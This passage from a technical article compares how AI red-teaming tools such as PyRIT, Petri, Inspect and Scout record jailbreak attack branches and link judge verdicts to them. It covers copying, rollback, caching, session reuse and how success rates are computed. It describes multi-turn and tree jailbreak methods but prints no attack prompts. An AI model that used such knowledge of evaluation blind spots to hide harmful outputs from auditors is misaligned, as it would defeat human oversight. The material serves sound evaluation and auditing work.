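- `get_active_conversation_ids()` returns the main conversation and the pruned ones.
- `get_pruned_conversation_ids()` returns only the pruned ones.

Despite its name, the "active" set includes pruned conversations because, according to the code comments, users can see them, whereas attacker transcripts are "internal implementation details". Leaving out attacker transcripts makes sense for a program that analyses the target's behaviour, since treating the attacker model's chat as target output would lead it to report disclosures that never happened. But an auditor who wants to know where a prompt came from needs the full set.

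All three methods depend on the labels the attack assigned. In the running example the attack pruned only T2b. T1 and T2 were still open when R4 ended the run, so they lost without being pruned. If the attack labels only T2b as pruned and lists all four attacker transcripts as related, the methods return the following:

| Set | Conversations returned |
|---|---|
| All | T1b, T2b, A1, A1b, A2, A2b |
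| Active | T1b, T2b |
| Pruned | T2b |

T1 and T2 are still in the database, with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 for their second responses, but the attack result doesn't list either conversation. This probably happens in real runs too, since the report from Microsoft's sample tree attack also left out the losing conversations. An attack could fix this by labelling every losing branch as pruned, but then an auditor couldn't tell a branch the attack rejected from one that was still open at the end. In this example, an auditor can still find T1 and T2 because a copied message keeps the identifier of its original.

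Pairing a target conversation with its attacker transcript is harder. In Microsoft's *pyrit.models*, a reference to a related conversation contains an identifier, a type and a description. The references have no order, and no field connects A1b to T1b. An attack could record the pairing in the description, but it might not survive storage. In Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.memory.memory_models*, the database row keeps one list of pruned conversations and one list of attacker transcripts. When PyRIT loads the row, it gives every attacker transcript the same description, "adversarial chat conversation", and loses references of any other type.

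An auditor can fall back on matching the text. P4 appears as a new draft in only one attacker transcript, A1b. P1 is less useful because it appears in both A1 and its copy, A1b. PyRIT stores each prompt both before and after any converters, which are programs that rewrite a prompt, for example by encoding it. The auditor should compare the attacker's draft with the version from before conversion.

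PyRIT's score also has no field that identifies the request the scorer sent to the judge model, so an auditor can't trace a score to the exact text the judge read. The score records the judge's rationale, the time, and the scorer and its settings, but all five scores in the running example would list the same scorer. When a score covers a whole conversation, `message_piece_id` identifies only one message, and the auditor has to infer the wider scope from the scorer's identity. The database code even accepts a score with no message piece, in which case the auditor has nothing to look up.

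### How PyRIT's result object grew

PyRIT's summary records contained much less in early 2025. Microsoft's *pyrit.orchestrator.MultiTurnAttackResult* had three fields: a conversation identifier, the objective, and whether the attack achieved it. For the running example, it would have stored T1b, the objective and "true". It would have left out the score, which was available only through the conversation, and the other seven transcripts.

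Its successor later that year, Microsoft's *pyrit.orchestrator.OrchestratorResult*, added a score and a status. Some status values, such as "success" and "failure", described how an attack ended, while "pruned" and "adversarial_generation" described what a conversation was for. Each object still had only one conversation identifier. To mark T2b as pruned, a program would have needed a second result object, connected to T1b's only by the wording of the objective. Anyone calculating a success rate from these objects would also have had to filter out the ones that didn't record how an attack ended.

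The 2026 attack result records the outcome (success, failure or undetermined) separately from the type of each related conversation. The stored row also links directly to the last response and the last score, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.memory.AttackResultEntry*.

The newer object also has its own identifier, `attack_result_id`. In the earlier database code, PyRIT generated an identifier when it saved the row but left it out of the object it later loaded. Records of larger test scenarios instead listed each attack by the identifier of its main conversation. That identifier stood for the whole run, which is likely to cause confusion when the run contains eight transcripts.

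The field that links a score to its text in Microsoft's *pyrit.models.Score* was renamed from `prompt_request_response_id` to `message_piece_id`, though the database column kept the old name at least for a while. PyRIT also used to record the target on every message piece and now records it once per conversation. "Target" here means whichever model the conversation is with, so the record for an attacker transcript should name the attacker model. An auditor who combines older and newer databases has to allow for these changes.

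Exporting the results may also lose the richer record. DefectDojo, a platform for tracking security findings, turns each imported PyRIT attack result into one finding, with one conversation identifier and the verdict on the final response. It doesn't import failed attacks. A team that worked only from DefectDojo would see T1b and the 0.9, but none of the other branches.

### An append-only event log

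Anthropic released *Petri 2.0* in January 2026. A Petri 2 transcript file stores the edits that produced each conversation instead of the finished conversation. Petri's *Transcripts* calls this an append-only event log, meaning the program adds new events at the end without changing earlier ones. Each event contains an edit and specifies the views it applies to. A view is the list of messages for one participant or purpose, such as the target view or the judge view.

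There are four kinds of edit:

- An add event puts a message at the end of the view.
- A rollback event removes recent messages, either a given number of them or back to a given message.
- A reset event replaces the view's messages with a new list, which is empty by default.
- A JSON patch event changes data that is already in the view.

To build the target view, a program starts with an empty list, reads the log in order and applies every event that names that view. It builds the auditor view, which is Petri's name for the attacker transcript, from the log in the same way. In the documentation's example, the rollback event names the target and combined views but not the auditor view, so the attacker model's history still contains the abandoned branch. The combined view loses that branch, although someone auditing the run might expect from the view's name that it contains everything.

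Petri 2 could not store the running example unchanged, because an audit has one attacker model and one target conversation that moves back and forth. The branches have to happen one after another. Suppose the attacker model explores T2 first, then T1, then T1b:

| Events | Edit | Target view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | add P2, R2, P5, R5 | P2, R2, P5, R5 |
| 5 | roll back four messages | empty |
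| 6 to 9 | add P1, R1, P3, R3 | P1, R1, P3, R3 |
| 10 | roll back two messages | P1, R1 |
| 11 and 12 | add P4, R4 | P1, R1, P4, R4 |

The final view contains only the four messages of T1b, while the add-only view lists all ten messages, without duplicates, in the order the program added them. PyRIT would store 14 message pieces for the same target conversations because it copies both opening exchanges. T2b is missing from the target view, and its off-topic draft appears only in the auditor view.

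A reset at event 5 would produce the same final view as the rollback, but it might not produce the same add-only view, because that view is documented to keep rolled-back messages, with no mention of messages cleared by a reset. The cleared messages are still in the log, so an auditor can recover them by reading the events directly.

The difference between the two views can easily lead an auditor to attribute a criticism to the wrong response. Suppose the judge reads the add-only view and criticises message 4. In that view, counting from the first prompt, message 4 is R5, which scored 0.4 during the attack. In the final view, message 4 is R4, which scored 0.9. An auditor who checked the criticism in the final view would read a response from a different branch and could not tell from the message number that it was the wrong one.

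The final view can also make the target look more careful than it was. In the documentation's example, the target gives a date for its knowledge cutoff, the program rolls back that answer, and the target then replies that it is unsure because the evidence conflicts. The final view contains only the second answer.

Petri's judge would return one set of scores for the whole audit instead of the five separate scores in the running example. Petri 2 puts the judge's messages from every evaluation attempt in a separate view, so an auditor can read the exchange that led to the verdict. This is a clear advantage over PyRIT's score record. However, Petri 2 puts the final judge output in the file's metadata, so if there were several attempts, the auditor has to work out which one produced it.

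Because the events are in order, an auditor can also rebuild a view as it stood at an earlier moment. If a JSON patch changed a message after the judge had read it, replaying the log up to the judge's first message should restore the earlier wording. To connect a prompt such as P4 to the attacker model's reasoning, the auditor can find the event that added the prompt to the target view and read the attacker model's messages just before it.

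### A tree of spans

Petri has since changed its design. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May 2026 that Petri 3.0 separates the attacker model from the target in the software. Anthropic transferred the project to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, at the same time as the release. According to Meridian Labs' changelog, users can read the new audits in Inspect's own viewer. A script written for Petri 2 files therefore can't be expected to read a Petri 3 audit.

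Inspect also records a sequence of events, but it groups them into spans. A span is the section of the log between a begin event and an end event that share an identifier. The begin event can specify a parent span, so spans can be nested. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, a model event records one call to a model, including the model's role, the full list of input messages and the output. A score event records a score and whether it was intermediate or final.

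With the model event, an auditor can skip much of the reconstruction that the other designs require. For R4, the recorded input would be P1, R1 and P4, exactly what the target received, so the auditor doesn't have to replay any rollbacks. The judge's model event likewise contains the text the judge received, including the grading instructions and any attack prompt. An auditor could use it to check for the kind of error promptfoo had, where graders evaluated the attacker's words instead of the target's.

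The score event has no field for the judged message or for the model event in which the judge reached its verdict. Its `target` field in Inspect means the expected answer to a test question, not the model under test. The auditor therefore has to match the 0.9 to a judge call by the score's position in the log. This is easy if the tool puts each judge call and its score in their own span, but if several branches run at once and share a span, neighbouring events could belong to different branches.

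Scout, Meridian Labs' tool for analysing transcripts, builds a timeline from these events. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes a timeline as a tree of spans, each of which represents an agent, a tool or a scorer. A span has a `content` list for the path the run kept and a `branches` list for the paths it discarded. Each branch has its own content and a `forked_at` field, which gives the identifier of the event where the branch diverged.

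With the order of events from the Petri version above, the target's part of the running example could look like this:

- Content: P1, R1, P4, R4
- Branch forked at R1: P3, R3
- Branch forked at the start of the conversation: P2, R2, P5, R5

The `forked_at` field shows how much of the kept path a discarded branch shares, which PyRIT's "pruned" label does not. R3 followed R1, so it shares its opening with the successful answer, whereas R5 belongs to a separate attempt. The field doesn't record why the run abandoned a branch.

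Scout's scans use the same tree. A scanner is a question for a judge model about a transcript, such as whether the agent behaved harmfully. With timeline scanning turned on, Scout runs the scanner on each span separately and returns a result for each. A `depth` setting limits how far down the tree it scans. For an agent with three direct sub-agents, a depth of 1 gives one result and a depth of 2 gives up to four. Scout doesn't combine results from different spans.

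The number of results for the running example would therefore depend on how the attack tool laid out the tree. If all the target's exchanges are in one span with two branches, a full scan gives the target one result. If each target conversation has its own span, T1, T1b and T2 get one result each. T2b gets none, because Scout scans only spans that contain model events and the target gave no new answers there. Meridian Labs' description of scanning covers spans and their children but doesn't mention discarded branches, so with a single target span, the result may not cover R2, R3 or R5.

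A single result for a span can come from several judge calls. If a span is too long for the judge model, Scout splits it into segments, asks the question about each and merges the answers. The merged answer to a yes-or-no question is yes if any segment gets a yes. For a numeric question, Scout takes the mean by default. Segment scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 would give 0.4, which is below the running example's threshold of 0.8 even though one segment exceeded it. An auditor who needs to know which segment scored 0.9 has to go back to the separate calls.

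Two other defaults affect what a Scout result covers. Long-running agents sometimes compress their earlier messages to save space, which Meridian Labs calls compaction. Scout normally rejoins the parts, but a scan can also cover only the part after the last compaction. Scout also skips what it classifies as utility spans, which are single-turn helpers with a different system prompt, such as a program that writes titles. PAIR's target conversations also have only one turn, so if a tool stored each one as a separate span with its own system prompt, Scout might classify it as a utility span and skip it. An auditor should therefore check the `utility` field before treating a missing result as a clean one.

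Without timelines, Scout gives a simpler record. Meridian Labs' *Transcript API* describes a transcript's messages as the "main message thread" and its score as the headline value. In the running example, these would most likely be T1b and 0.9. A search for transcripts scoring below 0.5 would miss this run, even though three of its five responses scored below 0.5.

Some transcripts have no verdict to link. Since version 3.0.6, if the judge model refuses to score an audit, Petri keeps the transcript and stores an empty result with a note of the refusal. In earlier versions, the refusal caused an error that crashed the sample.

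Tools can also link a verdict to a conversation by name. *A multi agent extension for Petri* adds several targets to one audit and creates a judge for each, with a name such as `target-0`. The user chooses a transcript from a drop-down menu, so the verdict and transcript on screen belong together only if the user picks the transcript whose name matches the verdict.

### Trials, groups and flat lists

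Dreadnode, a company with a platform for AI red teaming, uses a simpler tree. In Dreadnode's *Traces*, the top span is the attack and each span below it is a trial, meaning one attempt. A trial contains a target call, with the prompt and the response, and an evaluator call, with the judge's score. The running example would become five trials, one for each response. The evaluator call that gave 0.9 would be in the same trial as R4, so it would be clear which response was scored and which judge call scored it.

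The trace tree records branches less well. Its documented levels don't include a link from a trial to the one it continued, or a span for the attacker model. R4's trial would show the full prompt text, but an auditor might have to recognise R1's exchange in it to discover that T1b branched from T1. Dreadnode also keeps a list of pruned trials, defined as trials skipped because they failed a constraint. T2b would be on that list, while T1 and T2 would count as completed trials. This avoids the gap in PyRIT's labels, where a branch that loses without being pruned can disappear from the summary.

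Docent, a transcript analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce, groups transcripts. Transluce's *Transcript* defines a transcript as a sequence of messages from a single agent's perspective. A transcript can belong to a group, a group can have a parent group, and every group belongs to one agent run. Someone who imported the running example could put T1b and A1b in one group to record which attacker transcript goes with which conversation. They could also make that group a child of T1's group. The parent link would show that the two groups are related, but not at which message the conversations diverged.

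Docent assigns its own identifiers to transcripts and groups, and users can't set them. If T1b were imported into Docent, it would get a new identifier, and a table of PyRIT scores that still referred to T1b would no longer match anything. The importer therefore has to save the old identifier in the transcript's metadata. Docent labels each message with a short name for the transcript followed by the message's position, so `T0B3` is the fourth message of the first transcript. This label is much less ambiguous than "message 4", provided that the order of the transcripts stays the same.

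Some tools store much less. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent toolkit, describes a report with one flat list of messages per attack. Separate run statistics give the numbers of backtracks and pruned branches. In the running example, an auditor would learn from these statistics that the attack pruned one branch, but the report would have no place for the branch's text. If the attacker model declines to continue, its refusal appears as the last entry in the list, although the target never received it. An auditor has to notice that this entry has its own role, `attacker_refused`, to avoid mistaking the entry for the target's refusal.

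### Four questions for a stored verdict

The table compares what an auditor can find out from the stored records alone. For Docent, the answers depend heavily on what the person importing the data chose to keep.

| Design | Which text was judged? | Which branch is it on? | Which attacker transcript produced it? | Which judge call issued the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT's database | Yes for a single response; a conversation score names only one message | Yes, but the fork has to be traced through copied messages | Only by matching the text | No, only the scorer and its settings |
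| Petri 2's event log | The audit as a whole; single messages only through the judge's citations | Yes, by replaying the rollbacks | Yes, there is one, and the order of events shows the place | Yes, unless there were several attempts |
| Inspect and Scout timelines | Yes, in the input of the judge's model event | Yes, from `forked_at` | Usually, from the attacker's span and the order of events | Usually, from its position near the score |
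| Dreadnode's trace tree | Yes, the target call in the same trial | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, the evaluator call in the same trial |
| Docent's groups | Only if the importer recorded it | Partly, from parent groups | Yes, if the importer grouped them together | Only if the importer recorded it |

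## What copying, rollback and caching do to verdicts

A stored link between a verdict and its text can still fail if the text can no longer be identified. Attack tools copy messages into new conversations, roll conversations back and reuse earlier model outputs to save money. Some also edit messages after logging them. PyRIT mostly preserves the link when it copies messages, with one awkward case.

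### How PyRIT copies a conversation

In the running example, PyRIT makes T1b by copying T1 after its first exchange. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.memory.memory_interface*, from a release with older class names, contains the steps:

1. The program loads every message piece in T1 and makes separate copies of them in memory.
2. It gives each copy a new identifier.
3. It leaves a field called `original_prompt_id` unchanged. In an original message this field holds the message's own identifier, so the copies of P1 and R1 still point to the originals in T1.
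4. It replaces the conversation identifier with a new one, T1b, and saves the copies as new rows.

A copy of a copy also points directly to the original. If the attack branched again from T1b, the third R1 would point directly to the R1 in T1.

Copying creates no new scores. When a program saves a score, PyRIT looks up the message the score refers to. If that message is a copy, PyRIT links the score to the original instead. If somebody re-judged R1 in T1b, PyRIT would attach the new verdict to R1 in T1. Both conversations would show it, because copies "share scores with their originals", according to a comment in the code. If the lookup finds no message, PyRIT logs an error but still includes the score in the batch it saves.

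Sharing a verdict between the two conversations is correct when the verdict covers one unchanged response and the judge read nothing that came after it. The target wrote R1 once and the judge read it once. The messages before R1 are also the same in both conversations, so the verdict holds for the copy even if the judge read P1 as context.

Matching by `original_prompt_id` is also safer than matching by wording. Targets often repeat stock refusals, so two separate responses can have the same text, and a text match would merge their verdicts. In Microsoft's newer code for message pieces, Python's ordinary equality test never matches a copy to its original, because it requires both the pieces' own identifiers and their conversation identifiers to match.

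For the current release, Microsoft's June 2026 documentation confirms that copies get new identifiers and keep `original_prompt_id`, but it doesn't describe relinking or the removal of duplicates. It still lists `get_prompt_scores()`, which removed duplicates in the older code. In January, PyRIT contributor rlundeen2 (2026) proposed in *MAINT FIX* to deprecate that method and have users get scores through attack results instead. A team can check its own version by copying a short conversation, scoring a copied message and reading the identifier in the saved score.

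The older code kept the original's timestamp on each copy, but newer releases give each copy a new one. The copy of R1 in T1b can therefore have a later timestamp than its 0.3 verdict. An auditor who sorted the records by time might conclude that the judge had scored some other text, because R1 would appear to have been written after the verdict. The timestamp on the original row is more useful.

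A copied message also needs to keep its stored role. PyRIT lets users start a conversation with invented assistant messages, which it stores under the role `simulated_assistant`. When it sends them to a model, it changes the role to `assistant`. In code comments, Microsoft tells programmers to use the stored role when they duplicate messages. If a custom attack copied these messages with the role `assistant`, an invented message would look like the target's own answer in every branch, and an auditor could blame the target for it.

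### Five verdicts, seven rows

An auditor who wants one table of responses and scores has to join two database tables, which means combining the rows that have a matching value. Joining on `original_prompt_id` gives this result for the running example:

| Conversation | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | R1 | 0.3 |
| T1 | R3 | 0.2 |
| T1b | copy of R1 | 0.3 |
| T1b | R4 | 0.9 |
| T2 | R2 | 0.5 |
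| T2 | R5 | 0.4 |
| T2b | copy of R2 | 0.5 |

The judge issued five verdicts, but the table has seven rows. Computing the results over rows instead of verdicts lowers the mean score from 0.46 to 0.44 and the share of responses above the threshold from 20% to 14%.

The error can be much larger in a Crescendo run. Suppose the target answers nine questions and then refuses the tenth question ten times in a row. PyRIT backtracks after each refusal, so the run leaves eleven conversations that all contain the same nine answers. If the main judge scored each answer once, the join turns nine verdicts into 99 rows. The size of the error depends on where the target refused, because the join would repeat nothing if all ten refusals had come at the opening question. Crescendo opens with harmless questions, so the repeated rows will mostly have low scores, and the target will look safer than it was.

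Joining on each message's own identifier gives five rows, the right number for counts and averages. But it leaves the copied responses in T1b and T2b without scores, so an auditor could think the judge had skipped them. Seven rows are fine for displaying each conversation with its scores.

In the older code, `get_prompt_scores()` removes duplicates by keeping one message for each `original_prompt_id` before it collects the scores, so a single query covering the whole run returns five scores. But it does this only within one query. An auditor who called it once for each conversation and combined the lists would get seven scores again. Every score has its own identifier, so the simplest safeguard is to count distinct score identifiers at the end.

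In older databases, a search for scores under one attack can return verdicts that the judge issued during an earlier one. This happens if the older copying function gave a copied conversation a new attack identifier, which the June 2026 version has no option to do.

A join can also lose verdicts. When a program judges text that it never stored as a message, Microsoft tells programmers to clear the message identifier but still save the score, so that statistics such as a batch's refusal rate include it. A join to the message table leaves these scores out. An auditor who calculates a refusal rate from joined records may get a different figure from the one PyRIT reports, even if there are no mistakes in the judging.

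### When the verdict covers a whole conversation

Copies of a conversation can't reliably share a verdict if the judge read beyond the message the score is attached to. This can happen with PyRIT's conversation scorer, which accepts any message and then evaluates the full history.

Both of Microsoft's worked examples pass the first message to the scorer. In the guide to combining scorers, that message is the user's opening question. In the *Conversation History Scorer*, which measures how much a model's behaviour changes under questioning, it is the system prompt.

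Suppose an auditor follows these examples and scores the whole of T1b by passing in its copy of P1. The scorer combines all four messages in T1b into one temporary message, which the judge reads and scores 0.9. In the code around a draft change to PyRIT from spring 2026, this temporary message takes its `original_prompt_id` from the message passed in. If the saved score is linked to the copy of P1, the older relinking code relinks the score to the original P1, in T1.

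The score has no conversation identifier, so its link no longer leads to T1b. An auditor who follows the link arrives at T1, where the two responses scored 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 looks like a false positive, although the judge scored the text it was given correctly. If the auditor scores T1 in the same way, P1 will have two whole-conversation scores from the same scorer, 0.9 and 0.2. Only their times and written rationales could show which branch each one covers.

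The outcome depends on which message the auditor passes in:

| Message passed in from T1b | Where the older code stores the score | Conversations that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of P1 | P1 in T1 | T1 and T1b |
| Copy of R1 | R1 in T1 | T1 and T1b |
| P4 | P4 in T1b | T1b |
| R4 | R4 in T1b | T1b |

This comes from reading the code, not from a reported incident, and it depends on relinking, which the current documentation doesn't confirm. If the current release no longer relinks, the link should stay on the copy in T1b. If it still does, conversations with a system prompt are the most exposed, because every branch copied from one conversation shares that prompt. Scoring ten branches by the method in Microsoft's example would then put ten scores on a single message.

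Passing in the last message avoids most of the problem, because R4 belongs only to T1b. If the attack later copied T1b and continued from there, the copies would share the score. That would be accurate, because the score covers the text up to R4, which is the same in every copy.

T2b is an exception because both of its messages are copies. Whichever one the auditor chooses, the score goes to T2, where it could look like a verdict on all four of T2's messages. A more reliable rule is to store the conversation identifier and the last message covered with every whole-conversation score.

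### Branches that share a cached answer

Copying gives one response several identifiers. Caching can have a similar effect, but without a field like `original_prompt_id` to record it. A cache saves a model's output under a key calculated from the request. When a program sends the same request again, it gets the saved output instead of calling the model.

Caching usually saves money without reducing accuracy, but it can spoil an attack that uses rollback. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attacker model may roll back and resend the same message to try to get a different answer. Both branches then send the target exactly the same input. If the cache key depends only on that input, the second branch gets the first branch's answer.

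If P4 in the running example had the same wording as P3, T1 and T1b would send identical requests, and a shared cache entry would return R3 in both. The target would never produce R4, and the run would probably end in failure. An auditor would see the same response in two branches of the log and would most likely conclude that the target had resisted the request twice, when it had answered only once.

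Caching can change a success rate a lot. If the target gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, independently, then at least one of n branches succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10% and ten branches, that is about 65%. If all ten branches share one cached answer, the probability stays at 10%.

Petri 3.0.6 prevents this by adding the branch's path to the cache key. According to Meridian Labs, sibling branches created by rollback then get distinct keys even if their inputs are identical. The same release introduced the `cache` setting for audits, so this looks like a precaution rather than a fix for known bad results. Custom targets can also use the branch-specific cache, but one that does its own caching could still mix up its branches.

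For tools without this protection, an auditor must be able to tell whether the target gave the same answer twice or the tool reused a cached answer. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that Inspect's model events have included the provider's request and response identifiers since version 0.3.277. Two separate calls should have different response identifiers, even if the target gave the same answer both times. If the response identifiers match, the second answer probably came from the cache and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

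In logs from before version 0.3.286, a cache set never to expire reads back as expiring after a week. An auditor who trusted that setting could wrongly rule out a cached answer that was several months old.

Requests can also get mixed up without a cache. In version 0.3.277, UK AISI fixed a fault in how Inspect ran Hugging Face models. If a program sent requests for different models at the same time, Inspect could answer all of them with the first request's model and settings. A log might then present the attacker model's output as the target's. Even if the judge scored that text correctly, an auditor would draw a conclusion about the wrong model. A safe batching rule groups requests only if they use the same model and settings.

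Rollback can also cause errors when a tool rebuilds an earlier state by replaying the recorded steps. If the replay diverges from the record, the new branch continues from a conversation that doesn't match the log. An auditor would then judge the target's next answer against messages the target never received. Since version 3.0.4, Petri raises an error when a replay diverges. Stopping is clearly better than continuing, because the transcript of the mismatched branch would look normal.

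### Messages that change after logging

Inspect's model events record the input and output of each call, so an auditor normally doesn't have to reconstruct what the target saw. In older versions, however, an agent that edited a message in place could change what Inspect had already logged for earlier calls. UK AISI fixed this in version 0.3.284, released on 25 October 2026.

Editing a message in place means changing the existing message instead of creating a new one. In Python, the agent's conversation and the log can both refer to the same message object. If the agent then shortens the message in place, the log changes too. Copying the message when logging it prevents this. PyRIT's conversation code takes the same precaution when it duplicates messages, and its comments give a similar reason.

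In the running example, suppose the judge gives R4 its score of 0.9 and the agent then replaces most of R4 with a short placeholder to save space. An affected log would show the placeholder as the target's output, with that score attached. An auditor would naturally conclude that the judge had flagged harmless text. Edits to prompts could also mislead the auditor. If the agent removed an instruction from P4 after the target had followed it, the target would appear to have produced the harmful content without being told to.

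The judge's call may still contain the response's original wording. Judges usually receive a new text with the response pasted in among the grading instructions, and later edits to the message don't affect that text. An auditor with an older log can therefore compare the response in the target's event with the one in the judge's event. If they differ, the judge's version is better evidence of what the judge scored. This doesn't work if the program passed the judge the same message object, because any edit would have changed both records.

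Installing Inspect 0.3.284 doesn't restore the earlier wording in existing logs, since they never stored it separately. The Inspect version therefore matters when auditing results from before late October 2026 if the agent edited its messages. If the agent only added new ones, the older logs should be fine.

A SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if the text does, could also reveal a later edit. PyRIT can compute one for each message, but the program has to request it explicitly, and the hash helps only if somebody saved it before the edit.

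When a conversation grows too long for the model, Inspect can compact it by compressing earlier messages. Before version 0.3.277, this could drop the original task from the record, so neither the judge nor a person using the viewer would see it. The target might then appear to have acted without being asked. An auditor should check that the opening task is present before accepting a verdict on a compacted conversation.

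### Session identifiers that carry context over

The faults described so far affect the attack tool's own records, but with some targets the tool doesn't hold the whole conversation. A chatbot behind a web service often stores the history on its own server under a session identifier. The tool sends only the new prompt and the identifier, and the server adds the earlier messages.

In January 2026, Promptfoo added built-in support for session endpoints, for conversations in which the target keeps state (*Release Notes*, 2026). If a tool reuses a session identifier for attempts that are supposed to be independent, the server treats the second attempt as a continuation of the first.

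In the original TAP version of the running example, the target should receive each prompt without seeing any earlier exchange. If the tool sends P1 to P4 in order under one session identifier, the target has read three prompts and written three answers before it receives P4. The tool's log still shows five separate conversations of one exchange each. An auditor would conclude that P4 works by itself, and might report a single-turn jailbreak that nobody can reproduce. When P4 failed in a fresh session, the auditor might suspect the judge or assume that the developer had fixed the weakness.

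Earlier refusals in the same session could instead make the target more cautious, so that a prompt that would have worked alone fails. In either case, the verdict on the response may be correct, but the log is wrong about what produced it. The problem gets worse with more attempts. If a PAIR run of 90 queries used a single session, the last prompt would arrive after 89 exchanges that are missing from its transcript.

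Promptfoo's remedy is to generate a new session identifier for each iteration. This works for attacks whose attempts are meant to be independent, but it would break Crescendo, which needs the target to remember previous turns. In general, each target conversation should keep one identifier across all its turns, and each new attempt or branch should get a new one.

Rolling back a conversation with these targets takes more than deleting a refused question from the attack tool's history, because the question stays on the server. Unless the service can undo a turn, the tool has to open a new session and rebuild the messages that should be kept. Otherwise the log will show a branch without the refusal, while the target's history still contains it.

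Microsoft requires a new conversation identifier for each copied branch in PyRIT, because continuing two branches under one identifier would corrupt the stored history. PyRIT also raises an error if a program registers an existing conversation with a different target. Registering it again with the same target has no effect, because a program may do so at every turn of a normal conversation. This check would therefore not catch a program that mistakenly reused an identifier for a second attempt on the same target.

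A missing identifier causes the opposite problem. In the May 2026 message code, a message created without a conversation identifier got a new random one. One conversation could split into several, and an auditor might read a follow-up question as an opening prompt. According to the June documentation, every stored message must have an identifier, and the storage layer never generates one.

Some context carries over outside the chat history. When Petri's attacker model restarts a conversation, the simulated tools from the earlier attempt remain by default, according to Meridian Labs. The tester may want this, but the target may then see a tool that the new transcript never introduces.

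Inspect had a similar issue with agents running at the same time. Since version 0.3.282, these agents keep separate tool state within a sample, which implies they could previously share it. If two branches shared a tool, one might find changes the other had made, and the cause would be in the other branch's transcript. An auditor who can't explain a target's action from its own conversation should check what the tools already contained before deciding that the verdict is wrong.

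## How many verdicts become one attack result

An attack result has one outcome, but the run behind it may have dozens of verdicts. Tools use different rules to reduce these verdicts to one outcome, so the same run can get different outcomes even if every verdict is correct and attached to the right text.

### Last score, best score and any success

The running example has scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, with a threshold of 0.8. A best-score rule uses the highest verdict, 0.9. An any-success rule records a success if at least one verdict reaches the threshold, as 0.9 does here. A last-score rule uses the verdict on the final response, which Microsoft's PyRIT stores as `last_score`.

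In a run with branches, it isn't obvious which response is final. R4 is the last response in the main conversation, T1b, so PyRIT should record its score, 0.9. But if the attack sent its three second-layer prompts at the same time, the target may have finished R5 after R4. An auditor who sorted all five verdicts by time and took the last would then get R5's score, 0.4, and call the run a failure.

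The rules also give different results when an attack continues after a success. If the attack had sent a third prompt in T1b and the target had refused, the judge might have given that refusal 0.1. The attack would then count as a failure by its last score but still as a success by its best score, 0.9. PyRIT mostly avoids this by stopping at the first true verdict, but Crescendo's published algorithm has no such stopping rule.

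In Strands, each attack method has a lightweight check that decides when to stop. A separate judge then reads the full conversation and gives what Strands Agents calls the authoritative verdict. The outcome comes from this final verdict, not from the verdicts issued during the attack. In the running example, the 0.9 might stop the attack and the final judge might give T1b a 0.6. If an auditor found both numbers, the difference would reflect two separate judgments rather than a storage error.

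### Several judges

When several judges score the same attack, Strands reports the highest score. It marks the attack as passed only if every judge that scored it passed it, so a single failing verdict makes the attack a breach. Microsoft's PyRIT can combine true/false judges with AND, OR or MAJORITY, where OR is the true/false version of the maximum. The `model_graded_qa` scorer in UK AISI's Inspect takes the majority by default.

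For example, three judges might score R5 at 0.4, 0.85 and 0.3. R5 then becomes the run's second success under the maximum rule but remains a failure under the majority rule.

A single stored verdict can already reflect the highest of several scores. Microsoft's *pyrit.score.FloatScaleThresholdScorer* describes a scorer that turns a graded score into true or false by comparing it with a threshold. If the underlying judge returns several scores, the scorer uses the highest by default. A stored "true" may therefore represent several scores, of which only one reached the threshold.

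### One success in one, four or five

The running example contains one success, but its success rate depends on what the auditor counts:

| Unit counted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 in 1, or 100% |
| Target conversations | 1 in 4, or 25% |
| Verdicts | 1 in 5, or 20% |

Leaving out T2b, where the target gave no new answer, would change the second rate to 1 in 3.

Two of these rates can appear on the same screen. In Dreadnode's *Assessments*, the overall attack success rate is the percentage of trials that achieved the goal, and a figure beside it gives successful attacks out of all attacks. The running example would show 20% beside 1/1. The screen also gives the percentage of trials pruned, but the documentation doesn't specify whether pruned trials stay in the success rate's denominator. If they do, T2b brings the total to six trials and the success rate falls to 17%.

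Research papers usually count objectives. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common attack success rate as the fraction of objectives for which at least one response succeeded. This is a reasonable measure of whether an attack can break a target within a given budget, but it doesn't show how often the target gives harmful answers.

The success rate per verdict doesn't show very well how often an attack succeeds, because most attacks stop when they succeed. Suppose one run succeeds on its first verdict and another fails after 99 verdicts. The success rate is 50% per run but 1% per verdict, and the 1% mainly reflects how long the failed run continued.

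Strands Agents applies the any-success rule a second time, across attack methods, so a test case counts as a breach if any method succeeds. In its sample report, two methods each attack three test cases. Four of the six attacks (66.7%) succeed, but all three cases count as breaches.

### The graded score that PyRIT lost

A tree attack needs graded scores because it has to rank branches that haven't succeeded yet. In the January 2026 draft pull request mentioned earlier, rlundeen2 reported "a pretty bad bug" in PyRIT's version of TAP. When PyRIT began accepting true/false scorers for these attacks, it lost the graded value behind each verdict. Every conversation then scored either 1 or 0, so the attack couldn't identify the best one.

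The bug wouldn't have changed the original running example, because the 0.9 becomes 1 and everything else becomes 0. But if R4 had scored 0.7 instead, no branch would have reached the threshold:

| Branch | Latest graded score | Value after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| T1b | 0.7 | 0 |
| T2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| T2b | 0.5, for its copied opening | 0 |

The attack has already pruned T2b and has room for two branches. With graded scores, it would keep T1b and T2. With every branch scored zero, the choice depends on how the code breaks ties. A random choice would drop T1b, the most promising branch, one time in three. A rule that kept the oldest branches would always drop T1b, because it is the newest of the three.

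If this were the last layer, the attack result could record T1 as the best conversation. An auditor would then read the lowest-scoring response in the run and conclude that the target had resisted firmly. The 0.7 score would belong to a conversation that the attack result might not list.

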